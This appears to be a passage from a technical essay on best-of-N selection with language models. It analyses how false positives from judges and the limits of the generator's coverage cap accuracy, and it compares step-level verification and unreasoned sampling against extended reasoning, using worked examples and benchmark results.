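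With these values, precision falls quickly. If the first program passes, it is correct 84% of the time. If it fails, the task is 83% likely to be hard, and a second program that passes is correct only 58% of the time. If the second also fails, a third that passes is correct 42% of the time.

An attempt is worthwhile only if the odds that a passing program is correct exceed the penalty. A penalty of 4 requires precision above 80%, so the system should try once and stop. With a penalty above about 5, it should not try at all.

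The decline was steeper for some generators than for others. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose sharply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. When the penalty was low, many more attempts were worthwhile for those two families. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

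Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar reports that the false-positive rate of HumanEval's original tests rises with the generator's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with single-try accuracy. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' finding, but the two results concern different quantities.

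Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is f in the formula. The first share depends on how many wrong programs the generator writes, while the second is calculated from the wrong programs alone. The example below applies Iyengar's two rates to 1,000 programs from a weak generator and 1,000 from a strong one. The numbers of correct programs are invented, and every correct program passes.

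| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 130 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 40 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 4% |

The strong generator's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass the tests as the weak generator's, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 67 for the weak generator and by only 3.2 for the strong one. The strong generator's starting odds are 60 times better, which more than makes up for the smaller multiplier.

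Wrong programs from strong models probably pass tests more often than those from weaker models because their errors are subtler. A program that works on ordinary inputs but fails on an empty list can pass a test suite with few cases, whereas a program that crashes immediately can't.

A judge's false-positive rate therefore depends on the generator as well as the judge. Someone who measures the rate on one generator's mistakes and then switches to a stronger generator will probably overestimate the judge. The rate also depends on whether the two models are related. Lu and colleagues found that stronger judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers came from the judge itself or from a model in the same family.

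### Choosing the threshold

A judge that gives scores needs a threshold, the lowest score at which it accepts a candidate. Raising the threshold lowers both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. An ROC curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold.

Setting a separate threshold for each generator can remove the effect of generator strength on how often wrong answers pass. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, both from 2024. With the same threshold for both generators, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar instead set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would produce.

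The reward models gave higher scores to the larger model's answers in general, whether right or wrong, so a threshold chosen for the smaller model was too lenient for the larger one. Raising the threshold undid the shift. A test suite that reports only pass or fail has no threshold to raise, and adding tests to it creates a different judge. The experiment compared only two generators on one benchmark, so the result may not hold for every reward model. Re-tuning the threshold doesn't remove the ceiling, because some wrong answers still score above the new one.

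*Give Up to Get More* (2026) sets thresholds from the wrong answers instead. It chooses what share of wrong answers may pass on a set of calibration problems, finds the matching threshold, and measures both rates on other problems. This controls the false-positive rate directly, which is useful for large pools. Both methods need answers already marked as right or wrong.

The best threshold depends on the number of candidates. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p = 0.2 and the judge has two possible settings. The lenient setting accepts 95% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, while the strict setting accepts 50% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones. With one candidate, the system succeeds 19% of the time on the lenient setting and 10% on the strict one. With eight candidates, it succeeds 44% and 54% of the time. With 32, the lenient setting remains at its ceiling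 of 44%, and the strict one reaches 85%. A larger pool gives the system more chances to replace a correct candidate that the judge rejected, but it doesn't reduce the share of accepted candidates that are wrong.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses this interaction in general and finds that coverage and the ROC curve together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best achievable result.

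### Correct candidates that the judge rejects

With a single candidate, the success formula reduces to τp. A filter can then only lower the success rate, because the system has no other candidate to return if the judge rejects a correct one. Iyengar measured this loss on SWE-Bench Verified. A 32-billion-parameter agent wrote software patches, and a language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. Without a filter, the agent's single attempt resolved 32.5% of issues. Accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, so the judge rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

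Iyengar's planning method used no filter with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Best-of-N selection avoids the loss that occurs when a filter rejects every proposal.

Scoring the filter by the drop from 32.5% to 25.1% counts a missing patch as equal to a wrong one, but many users would consider a wrong patch worse. If the judge also rejected half of the wrong patches (a figure invented for illustration), the filter would block about 34 wrong patches and seven correct ones for every 100 issues. That could be a good trade for a team that has to review every patch, and an even better one where a wrong patch could open a security hole.

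False negatives matter less when sampling takes little compute. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a system can keep sampling until the judge accepts a correct candidate. Resampling fails if the judge rejects every correct solution to a problem, and they say it is unclear whether that happens in practice.

Rejections are more harmful when a judge scores partial solutions, because discarding one also removes every complete solution that could have been built from it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* examines such searches on GSM8K and MATH with two older generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Guided search did better than repeated sampling with few samples, but its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and eventually it did worse. This happened because the judges misranked partial solutions and sometimes discarded all the valid ones.

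Rule-based checkers also reject correct answers, often for trivial reasons. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) examines programs that compare a model's mathematical answer with a known one. Depending on the configuration, they accepted between 0% and 100% of the same answers in scientific notation. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle. In such cases, standardizing the answers' format may help more than a better judge.

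### Checkers that almost never accept a wrong answer

If a judge never accepts a wrong candidate, f is zero and the ceiling rises to 100%. On the harder problem from the first example, with p = 0.01 and τ = 0.9, 500 candidates would then give a success rate of 98.9% instead of 8.3%.

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Stroebl and colleagues treat it as an oracle because any proof it accepts must be valid. Proof checkers are the best reply to the argument from false positives, because they show that it applies only to selection by fallible judges. With a sound proof checker, even a generator that is right once in 10,000 tries can succeed if it makes enough attempts.

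Perfect checkers are available for only a small part of what people want from AI models. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers on verification and classed only proof checkers for mathematics as oracles, meaning checkers that make no mistakes. They classed unit tests and language-model judges as imperfect. Even a proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question, so a person or another fallible judge has to do that.

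A nearly perfect judge still has a ceiling, but it becomes a problem at a lower value of p. With τ = 0.9, a judge that accepts one wrong candidate in 1,000 has a ceiling of 90% when one candidate in 100 is correct. When only one in 10,000 is correct, the ceiling is 8.3% again.

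## What no judge can recover from a pool of candidates

A judge that never errs has no precision ceiling, but it still fails whenever the generator hasn't written a correct candidate. This is the strongest reason to think the generator limits what generate-and-select can achieve. The argument rests on two short proofs that apply to any judge that only chooses among candidates, however good it becomes.

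### The oracle limit

Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, prove the limit in a few lines. Let Y(c) be 1 if candidate c is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let H be the largest value of Y(c) in the pool, so H is 1 if the pool contains a correct candidate and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever candidate ĉ the judge returns, it comes from the pool, so

Y(ĉ) ≤ H

Averaged over tasks and sampling randomness, the left side is the system's accuracy and the right side is coverage. Accuracy therefore can't exceed coverage, and the two are equal with an oracle judge.

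This proof doesn't assume that the candidates are independent, as the success formula for imperfect judges did. It holds even if the candidates are near-copies or come from several models, or if the generator reads its earlier attempts before writing the next one.

Even if a judge calculated that Tim saves $34, it could not select that answer from a pool that doesn't contain it. The system could send the judge's findings back to the generator for a new attempt, but it would then be doing more than selecting.

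The share of tasks that no judge can recover varies widely. It was about 8% for GPT-5.5's pools on Terminal-Bench V2 and 47% for pools from the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on HMMT.

### At most N times as likely

There is also a limit on how much selection can raise the chance of a rare output. Choose any kind of output, such as correct proofs, programs that use a particular algorithm, or one exact sentence, and suppose that each candidate is of this kind with probability q. The system can return such an output only if at least one of the N candidates is of that kind. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

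P(the system returns an output of that kind) ≤ Nq

This bound again holds whether or not the candidates are independent, and for any judge. If the generator produces an output with probability one in a million, a system that draws 1,000 candidates returns that output at most one time in a thousand. It needs at least 500,000 candidates for an even chance of returning it. The system never returns an output that the generator produces with probability zero.

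For best-of-N with independent candidates and no tied scores, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability. Let F be the chance that a random candidate scores no higher than output y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The system returns y when all N candidates score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so

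P(the system returns y) = F^N − (F⁻)^N

The difference F − F⁻ is q, the chance that the generator writes y. Factoring it out leaves a sum of N terms, each at most 1:

F^N − (F⁻)^N = q × (F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1)) ≤ Nq

Only outputs near the top of the judge's ranking become nearly N times as likely. With ten candidates, a rare output in the middle of the ranking becomes about 50 times less likely.

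Selection also changes the generator's overall behaviour rather slowly as the number of candidates, N, grows. Beirami and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most log N − (N−1)/N between the outputs with and without selection. This is 5.9 for a thousand candidates and 8.2 for ten thousand. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact, but it can be far too high. If the generator has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, because selection can at most make the better one certain.

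*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar bounds for a family of measures called Rényi divergences. At one extreme of the family, the measure depends only on the most amplified output, and the bound becomes log N, the logarithm of the N-fold limit. Engineers often welcome a small divergence because the model keeps its abilities. But a small divergence also means that selection rarely produces outputs the generator almost never writes.

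### How much probability is enough

The N-fold bound means that the generator must give good outputs enough probability for best-of-N to succeed. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is also sufficient if the judge is perfect. The paper compares the generator with a target, an imagined writer that does the task well, and measures how often the target writes a response that the generator is at least N times less likely to write. Suppose the target gives an answer half the time and the generator gives it once in 10,000 tries. The ratio is 5,000, so the answer counts as out of reach for N = 1,000 and within reach for N = 10,000. With a number of samples proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the target by roughly the share of the target's responses that are out of reach.

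Which candidates a model is likely to produce depends on its training, and the usual measure of training progress can be a poor guide to whether it will produce rare good ones. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and tracked the KL divergence from the target, which training on next-word prediction reduces. The divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. Picking the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with the lowest divergence gave lower pass@N than picking one through a tournament designed to find good coverage.

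The results on long answers are more encouraging. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence, which tends to grow with response length, so selection would be hopeless for long outputs. But in the graph task, longer problems raised the divergence without changing coverage.

### Good parts in different candidates

A pool can contain every step needed for a correct answer without containing a correct answer. In Tim's problem, the solution that ends in 44 uses the right meaning of "each" but omits Netflix, while the solutions that end in 42 include Netflix but use the wrong meaning. A judge cannot combine the correct steps, because it can only return one solution as it stands.

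Suppose a task has five independent requirements and each candidate meets each of them 30% of the time. Among 100 candidates, every requirement is almost certain to be met somewhere, since the chance that all 100 miss a given one is 0.7^100. But a single candidate meets all five with probability 0.3^5, or 0.243%, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00243)^100 ≈ 22%

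An oracle judge would therefore fail 78% of the time. Each further requirement multiplies the number of candidates needed by more than three.

| Requirements | One candidate meets all | At least one of 100 meets all | Candidates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | almost 100% | 9 |
| 2 | 9% | more than 99.9% | 32 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 22% | 1,232 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.06% | about 507,000 |

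If a system could combine parts from different candidates, rather than having to choose a whole candidate as the judge does, it would need only 13 candidates for a 95% chance of meeting all five requirements, provided that the parts fit together.

The example assumes the requirements are independent. If the same 30% of candidates met all five, a few samples would be enough. If the requirements conflicted, so that a program that ran fast enough always used too much memory, there might be no candidate that met them all. Real tasks probably fall between these extremes, with competent attempts tending to get several things right at once.

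Step-level judges partly avoid this problem because they select before the candidate is complete. Suppose each requirement concerns a separate part of the answer, and a perfect judge chooses among ten versions of each part before the generator writes the next. All five requirements are then met 87% of the time. Choosing among ten complete candidates uses about as much text and succeeds 2.4% of the time. The N-fold bound applies to each choice separately, so five choices can raise the probability of an output by up to N^5. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing block by block generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples. But this method needs a judge that can assess unfinished work, and real step-level judges sometimes discard every partial solution that could have succeeded.

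### Why coverage grows more slowly than the average suggests

Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 61% of MATH problems at least once in ten tries. If all the problems were equally hard, its average solve rate would give 96%. Bay and Yearick prove that this equal-difficulty figure is always too high when problems differ in difficulty. If the model solves a problem with probability θ, it fails n independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^n, which is a convex function of θ (it bends upwards). The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function at the average, so the true share of problems with no correct attempt is larger than the average solve rate implies.

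Coverage then rises slowly because the remaining problems are hard. If a model solves one problem half the time and another once in a thousand attempts, its coverage of the two is about 50% after ten attempts at each and only 82% after 1,000. More correct solutions to the easy problem do not raise coverage.

Bay and Yearick also derive the shape of the curve when solve rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The share of unsolved problems then falls in proportion to n^(−α) when the number of samples, n, is large. A small α means that many problems have solve rates close to zero. Halving the unsolved share requires multiplying the number of samples by 2^(1/α). If all problems were equally hard, each halving would instead take a fixed number of extra samples.

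Their estimates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH imply an α of about 0.29. The estimates come from logs of 10,000 attempts at each problem, which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues released with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). The table compares the coverage this α predicts with the measured coverage.

| Attempts per problem | If all problems were equally hard | Beta distribution | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
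| 10 | 96% | 59% | 61% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 94% | 98% |

The Beta curve is close at ten attempts but predicts too little coverage at 10,000. It implies that each halving of the unsolved share takes about 11 times as many attempts, but between 100 and 10,000 attempts, each halving took about four times as many. Few of the very hard problems were impossible for this model. Bay and Yearick prove that if a model can never solve some problems, its coverage levels off at the share it can solve.

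### When a second generator helps

Drawing some candidates from another model can add outputs that the first one rarely writes. For a fixed total of N samples and a perfect judge, Iyengar gives the exact condition under which some mixture covers more than generator A alone. If A and B solve a given problem with probabilities p_A and p_B, the condition is

E[(1 − p_A)^N × log(1 − p_B)] < E[(1 − p_A)^N × log(1 − p_A)]

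where E is the average over problems. The weight (1 − p_A)^N is the chance that all N of A's attempts fail, so the comparison depends mostly on problems that A leaves unsolved. B can be worse overall and still help if it does better on those.

In an invented set of 100 problems, generators A and B each solve the same 60 problems in half of their samples. Only A solves another 10, also in half of its samples, and only B solves another 5, in one sample out of ten. Neither ever solves the other 25. Twenty samples per problem from A cover 70 problems, and ten from each generator cover about 73. Assuming that the two generators' failures are independent would give an estimate of 89.

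Real generators also tend to fail on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH had a correlation of 0.80, and both models solved the same 38 of 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Iyengar calculated that mixing the two models would add 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but it added 1.6. Across the model pairs in the study, assuming independence overstated the gain by up to about 7 points.

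Much larger mixtures also leave some problems unsolved. Iyengar looked at 175 systems submitted to the SWE-Bench Verified leaderboard, using records accessed in October 2026. Together they left 26 of the 500 issues unresolved, so even an oracle choosing among all 175 patches for each issue would resolve only 94.8% of them. Some of those 26 may have faulty tests rather than being too hard. In the related SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution.

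The gaps depend on which generators are in the mixture. When Iyengar used small samples of the oldest systems to predict the coverage of the rest, every forecasting method greatly underestimated it because the newer systems were much stronger.

### A discriminator cannot supply missing images

Researchers in image generation met the same limit before language models made best-of-N popular. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator that makes images alongside a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) kept the discriminator after training and used it as a judge.

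Their method corrects the proportions of different images. If real images of type x occur with density p_d(x) and the generator produces them with density p_g(x), the system accepts each one with probability

p_d(x) / (M × p_g(x))

where M is the largest value of p_d/p_g. Multiplying by p_g(x) to get the density of accepted images cancels the generator's own proportions and leaves p_d(x)/M, which matches the real data. An ideal discriminator makes this possible because its output D satisfies D/(1 − D) = p_d/p_g. On average, the system has to generate M images for each one it accepts, so correcting a type that is 1,000 times too rare takes at least 1,000 images per accepted one.

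The proof requires that the generator can produce every kind of image in the real data. If p_g(x) is zero for some kind, there are no samples of that kind to accept. Azadi and colleagues say this requirement obviously fails on large datasets, and they treat their practical method as an approximation.

The filter's first test used points arranged in 25 small clusters. The filter raised the share of the generator's points that lay close to a cluster from 70% to 90%. The average number of clusters represented was 24.8 with and without it. The filter removed bad points without losing clusters, but the generator already reached almost every cluster, so there were almost no missing ones to recover.

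A cruder filter, which rejected everything below a fixed score, completely missed 5 of the 25 clusters. When the team also skipped the extra training that makes the discriminator more accurate, only 4 clusters remained, although the points in them were very good. A judge can therefore make the output less varied than the pool, and a high average quality can hide the loss.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method raised the Inception Score from 62.4 to 76.1. This score is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and the images cover many categories. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, improved less, from 14.8 to just under 14.

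*Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) criticises filters of this type for restricting the output to what the generator has learned, and instead uses the discriminator to alter the images. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) reports that filtering text with a discriminator gave no better combination of quality and diversity, even after a search over 100 discriminator settings.

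### How far sampling can raise coverage

The best reply is that these limits may seldom matter in practice. Brown and colleagues point out that a model which gives every sequence some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited samples. Language models normally do this, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely words. For such models, the oracle limit depends on how much compute is available for sampling.

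Their measurements, on models from 2024 and earlier, support this reply on many tasks. On MATH, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose to 98%. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system of the time resolved 43%. The smallest models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B's coverage on CodeContests rose from 0.02% to 7.1% with 10,000 samples.

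Sampling a weaker model several times could also be cheaper than sampling a stronger one once. With the same agent software, five attempts per issue by DeepSeek's model covered 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite issues for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per issue resolved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brown and colleagues also found that coverage curves for models in the same family had similar shapes but were shifted along the logarithmic sample axis. A stronger model in a family therefore needed fewer samples to reach the same coverage, by a roughly constant factor.

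High coverage on mathematics may partly reflect lucky answers, since the benchmarks check only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct GSM8K solutions and found valid reasoning in more than 90%, including most of the solutions to problems it rarely solved. This is good evidence for that model on easy problems, but it is less reassuring about Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose coverage on the harder MATH problems rose from 0.27% to 57% over 10,000 samples. Many MATH answers are short numbers, so a model that guesses thousands of times will get some right by chance.

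On MATH, coverage rose by more than 15 points between 100 and 10,000 samples, but the largest improvement in final-answer accuracy from voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. On programming tasks and formal proofs, where a program can check each candidate, the extra coverage led to more solved problems.

Even with those checks, Gemma-2B had no passing solution for about 93% of CodeContests problems after 10,000 attempts at each. All eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, had none for any problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Faulty tests may account for some of these failures, since 35 of the 122 problems they could check had test suites that rejected known correct solutions. But faulty tests can't explain why Pythia scored zero on the whole set, and a better judge would not have raised that score.

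## Whether many unreasoned samples can replace reasoning

The compute needed for a thousand quick attempts at a problem could instead be used for a few long ones, in which the model reasons, checks itself and backtracks. Quick attempts are the better use of compute on some tasks and nearly useless on others, depending mainly on how many steps in a row have to be right and whether a judge can intervene before an attempt is complete.

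### A task with ten steps

Suppose a task takes ten steps and the generator guesses each one correctly half the time. A complete guess is then correct once in 2^10 = 1,024 tries. Suppose also that a judge of finished answers accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 1,024 guesses, it accepts on average one correct answer and about ten wrong ones, so its precision is only about 9%.

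Now suppose the judge has the same error rates but checks every step. The generator proposes a step, tries again if the judge rejects it, and moves on once the judge accepts. An accepted step is correct with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 99.0%

and all ten are correct with probability 0.990^10 ≈ 90%. The judge accepts about half of the steps it sees, so a full solution takes roughly 20 samples of a single step. That is as much text as two complete guesses.

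| Method | Steps written, on average | Chance the result is correct |
|---|---|---|
| One guess, no judge | 10 | 0.1% |
| Complete guesses until the judge accepts one | about 910 | 9% |
| Complete guesses until a perfect judge accepts one | 10,240 | 100% |
| One step at a time, with the judge checking each | about 20 | 90% |

The step-by-step judge does better because it starts from even odds at each step, while the judge of finished answers starts from odds of 1 to 1,023. To match the 90%, the judge of finished answers could accept only about one in every 10,000 wrong answers. Repeating a check can also raise accuracy. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a solver is right 55% of the time, and a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer that passes one check is right 83% of the time, and one that also passes a second, independent check is right 95% of the time.

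All of this assumes that the judge can recognise a good partial solution as reliably as a good finished one, which may not be true. In Sudoku, for example, anyone can check a completed grid, but to know whether the puzzle can still be solved with a 7 in one corner, you may have to solve the rest of it.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient checker of finished answers doesn't guarantee an efficient checker of steps. The proof adds a switch to a hard logic puzzle, so that a solver succeeds either by turning the switch on or by solving the puzzle. A finished answer is easy to check. But leaving the switch off is a good first step only if the puzzle has a solution, and deciding that is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. The proof concerns the worst case, so a learned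 judge might still do well on the partial solutions that a generator typically writes.

### How errors add up over a long search

The same paper analyses a procedure it calls verifier-backed committee search. At each step, the generator proposes k possible next steps. Critics look at each proposal separately and discard those they reject. A comparator then votes on every pair of remaining proposals, and the system takes the one that wins the most pairings.

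If the chance of a mistake at each step is at most ε, a solution of L steps fails with probability at most L × ε, even if the mistakes aren't independent. In the ten-step example, ε is just under 1%, so the bound is 9.9%, and the true failure rate is 9.5%. At 100 steps the bound rises to 99%, and the example's judge would finish correctly only 37% of the time, so a judge that does well on short problems can be inadequate for long ones.

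Mistakes at a single step have two sources. All k proposals may be bad, or the committee may choose a bad one when a good one is available. For the second, Sunkaraneni and colleagues give the bound

k² × e^(−βm − 2rσ²)

Here m is the number of critic calls per proposal and β is the chance that one call rejects a bad proposal. The comparator casts r votes per pair, and each vote favors the good proposal with probability at least 1/2 + σ. A weak comparator is enough if the system can call it many times and the votes are independent. For example, if each vote is right 60% of the time, the majority of 231 votes picks the worse proposal less than 1% of the time. But a model that misreads a problem will often misread it again, so its votes may not be independent.

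Critics can also reject good proposals. If each call does so with probability γ, then m calls add at most mγ to the chance of losing a good proposal. This trade-off may appear in the paper's test on SWE-Bench Verified. Pairwise comparison alone resolved 75.8% of issues. Discarding patches that none of five critics approved raised this to 76.4%, and requiring all five to approve gave 76.0%. The best result leads the others by two or three issues out of 500, so the evidence is only suggestive.

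In that test, as in most of the paper's experiments, the committee chose among finished patches. Eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano, a small 2026 model, included a correct patch for 79.0% of issues, and the committee chose a correct one for 76.4% of issues. Each attempt, however, was a full agent run in which the model explored the code before answering. The result shows that a committee can choose well among reasoned candidates, but not that step-by-step selection works or that unreasoned guesses would have been good enough.

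### Training a judge to score steps

The best-known early step-level judge came from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of model-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. When choosing what to label, they favoured solutions that the current judge rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the judge had clearly missed an error in each. They used labels only up to the first wrong step.

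The judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4, learned to predict after every step whether that step was correct. A solution's score was the product of the predicted probabilities that each step was correct, so one low probability was enough to give the whole solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 give 0.09.

The system solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems when this judge chose from large pools of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two judges had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of label changed, and step labels again produced the better judge. In all these tests the judge ranked finished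 solutions. Step labels evidently make a better judge of whole answers, but the tests don't show whether such a judge can steer a generator partway through a solution.

Human labels are expensive, and later systems produce them automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how one of them, Math-Shepherd, does this. A model writes several continuations of a partial solution, and the label for the latest step is the fraction of them that reach the known answer. If three of eight reach it, the label is 0.375. The label therefore depends on the model that writes the continuations. A sound step gets a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for that model, and a flawed step can get credit when a continuation reaches the answer by luck.

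*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that labels for agents similarly come from eventual outcomes, because it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. It also cites recent work that trains step-level judges with formal verification tools instead of human labels. It proposes replacing the learned judge, where possible, with a program that checks each step against declared rules. This avoids prediction errors, but only for properties that someone can write as rules. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step-level judges are also prone to bias and to errors on material unlike their training data.

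### When guided search falls behind

The usual way to use a step-level judge is beam search. The generator writes K candidate first steps, the judge keeps the best b, and the generator continues each of these in K/b ways. The cycle repeats until b solutions are complete.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, this kind of search beat repeated sampling at first and then fell behind. The judges were 7-billion-parameter models that predicted either whether each step was correct or whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer. The table gives the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between guided search and repeated sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

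| Judge and number of finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness, 1 solution | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Step correctness, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |
| Chance of success, 1 solution | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Chance of success, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |

The losses at 32 solutions were mostly larger on harder problems, where good partial solutions were rarer and guidance should have been most useful. They were also larger when the judge's training included no problems of that difficulty.

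To find out why, the researchers completed partial solutions many times to see which could still succeed. Between 77% and 89% of the failures in searches guided by the second kind of judge happened because the judge discarded every good partial solution at some step. Repeated sampling can't fail this way because it doesn't discard partial solutions.

The comparison counted finished solutions rather than compute, which favored search. For each solution it finished, the search generated about eight versions of every step, and the judge had to process those too. Search did worse at 32 solutions despite using far more compute, and the extra compute also makes its lead at one solution look less impressive.

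However, the table shows only coverage, and Brown and colleagues found that practical selection methods gained little from extra coverage on MATH. A search that finds fewer correct solutions might therefore give final answers about as good as one that finds more. The study also didn't test larger judges, and its step labels came from Math-Shepherd data that the researchers describe as noisy.

Relying less on the judge, by choosing partial solutions at random but favoring those with better scores, raised the success rate of individual selections by 1.6 to 11.8 points. It also helped to finish each partial solution once and have the same judge score the finished version, and this worked best when the system ignored the partial solution's score. The judges assessed finished work better than unfinished work, so the assumption behind the ten-step example was false, at least for these judges.

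### Skipping the reasoning and sampling more

One direct way to test unreasoned samples is to take a model that normally reasons and stop it from doing so. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which usually writes a long exploratory passage before its solution. They filled in that passage with one sentence stating that the thinking was finished, and the model then went straight to a worked solution.

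With no limit on length, the model used between a fifth and a half as many tokens when it skipped the thinking. A single sample without thinking was less accurate on mathematics and programming, but the gap in coverage (the share of problems that at least one sample solves) closed as the number of samples grew. On two collections of formal theorems, the model did about equally well with and without thinking, even with one sample.

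The formal theorems also showed the clearest advantage for sampling, because a proof checker could pick out any valid proof. On these theorems, parallel samples without thinking matched the accuracy of one full-length reasoned attempt while using a quarter of the total tokens and a seventh of the waiting time.

Contest mathematics had no such checker, so Ma and colleagues used a vote weighted by the model's confidence. They gave both modes the same token limit per sample. If the model hit the limit, they made it answer immediately.

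| Contest and token limit | Coverage, thinking | Coverage, no thinking | Chosen answer correct, thinking | Chosen answer correct, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 73.3% | 77.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 40.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% |

Skipping the thinking scored higher in every row, though each AIME difference in chosen answers is one problem out of 30. On AIME 2025, most of the extra coverage did not lead to more correct chosen answers. The selection rule could also reverse the result. When the system returned the sample in which the model was most confident, AIME 2024 accuracy was 20% without thinking and 40% with it. Skipping the thinking did less well on programming tasks, where answers rarely match and so can't be chosen by vote.

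The token limits put the reasoning mode at a disadvantage, because a model that would normally think for thousands of tokens has probably not reached a conclusion when it has to answer after 700. On AMC 2023, accuracy at that limit was 28.9% with thinking and 51.3% without. This result is useful if tokens are that scarce, but it compares an interrupted method with a complete one. With limits of around 3,500 tokens, a single sample with thinking was already more accurate.

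In the paper's most striking result, sampling without thinking scored 55.8% on a set of Olympiad problems, against 54.1% for full-length reasoning, with a ninth of the waiting time. However, waiting time depends only on the length of the longest parallel sample. If a system draws more than nine samples of that length, it writes more text in total than the single long answer.

### A task where short attempts fail

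The opposite result comes from puzzles that force a model to take many steps in order. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) gave models a shuffled list of connections between numbered points, which form two separate networks. The model is given a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination can be reached from the start.

In the simplest version, each network is a single line of L connections. If the model can look up only one point's neighbours at a time, and does so fewer than about L/2 times, its answer is exactly as good as a coin flip. Consistent with this, voting over chains below some minimum length didn't help in tests on reasoning models.

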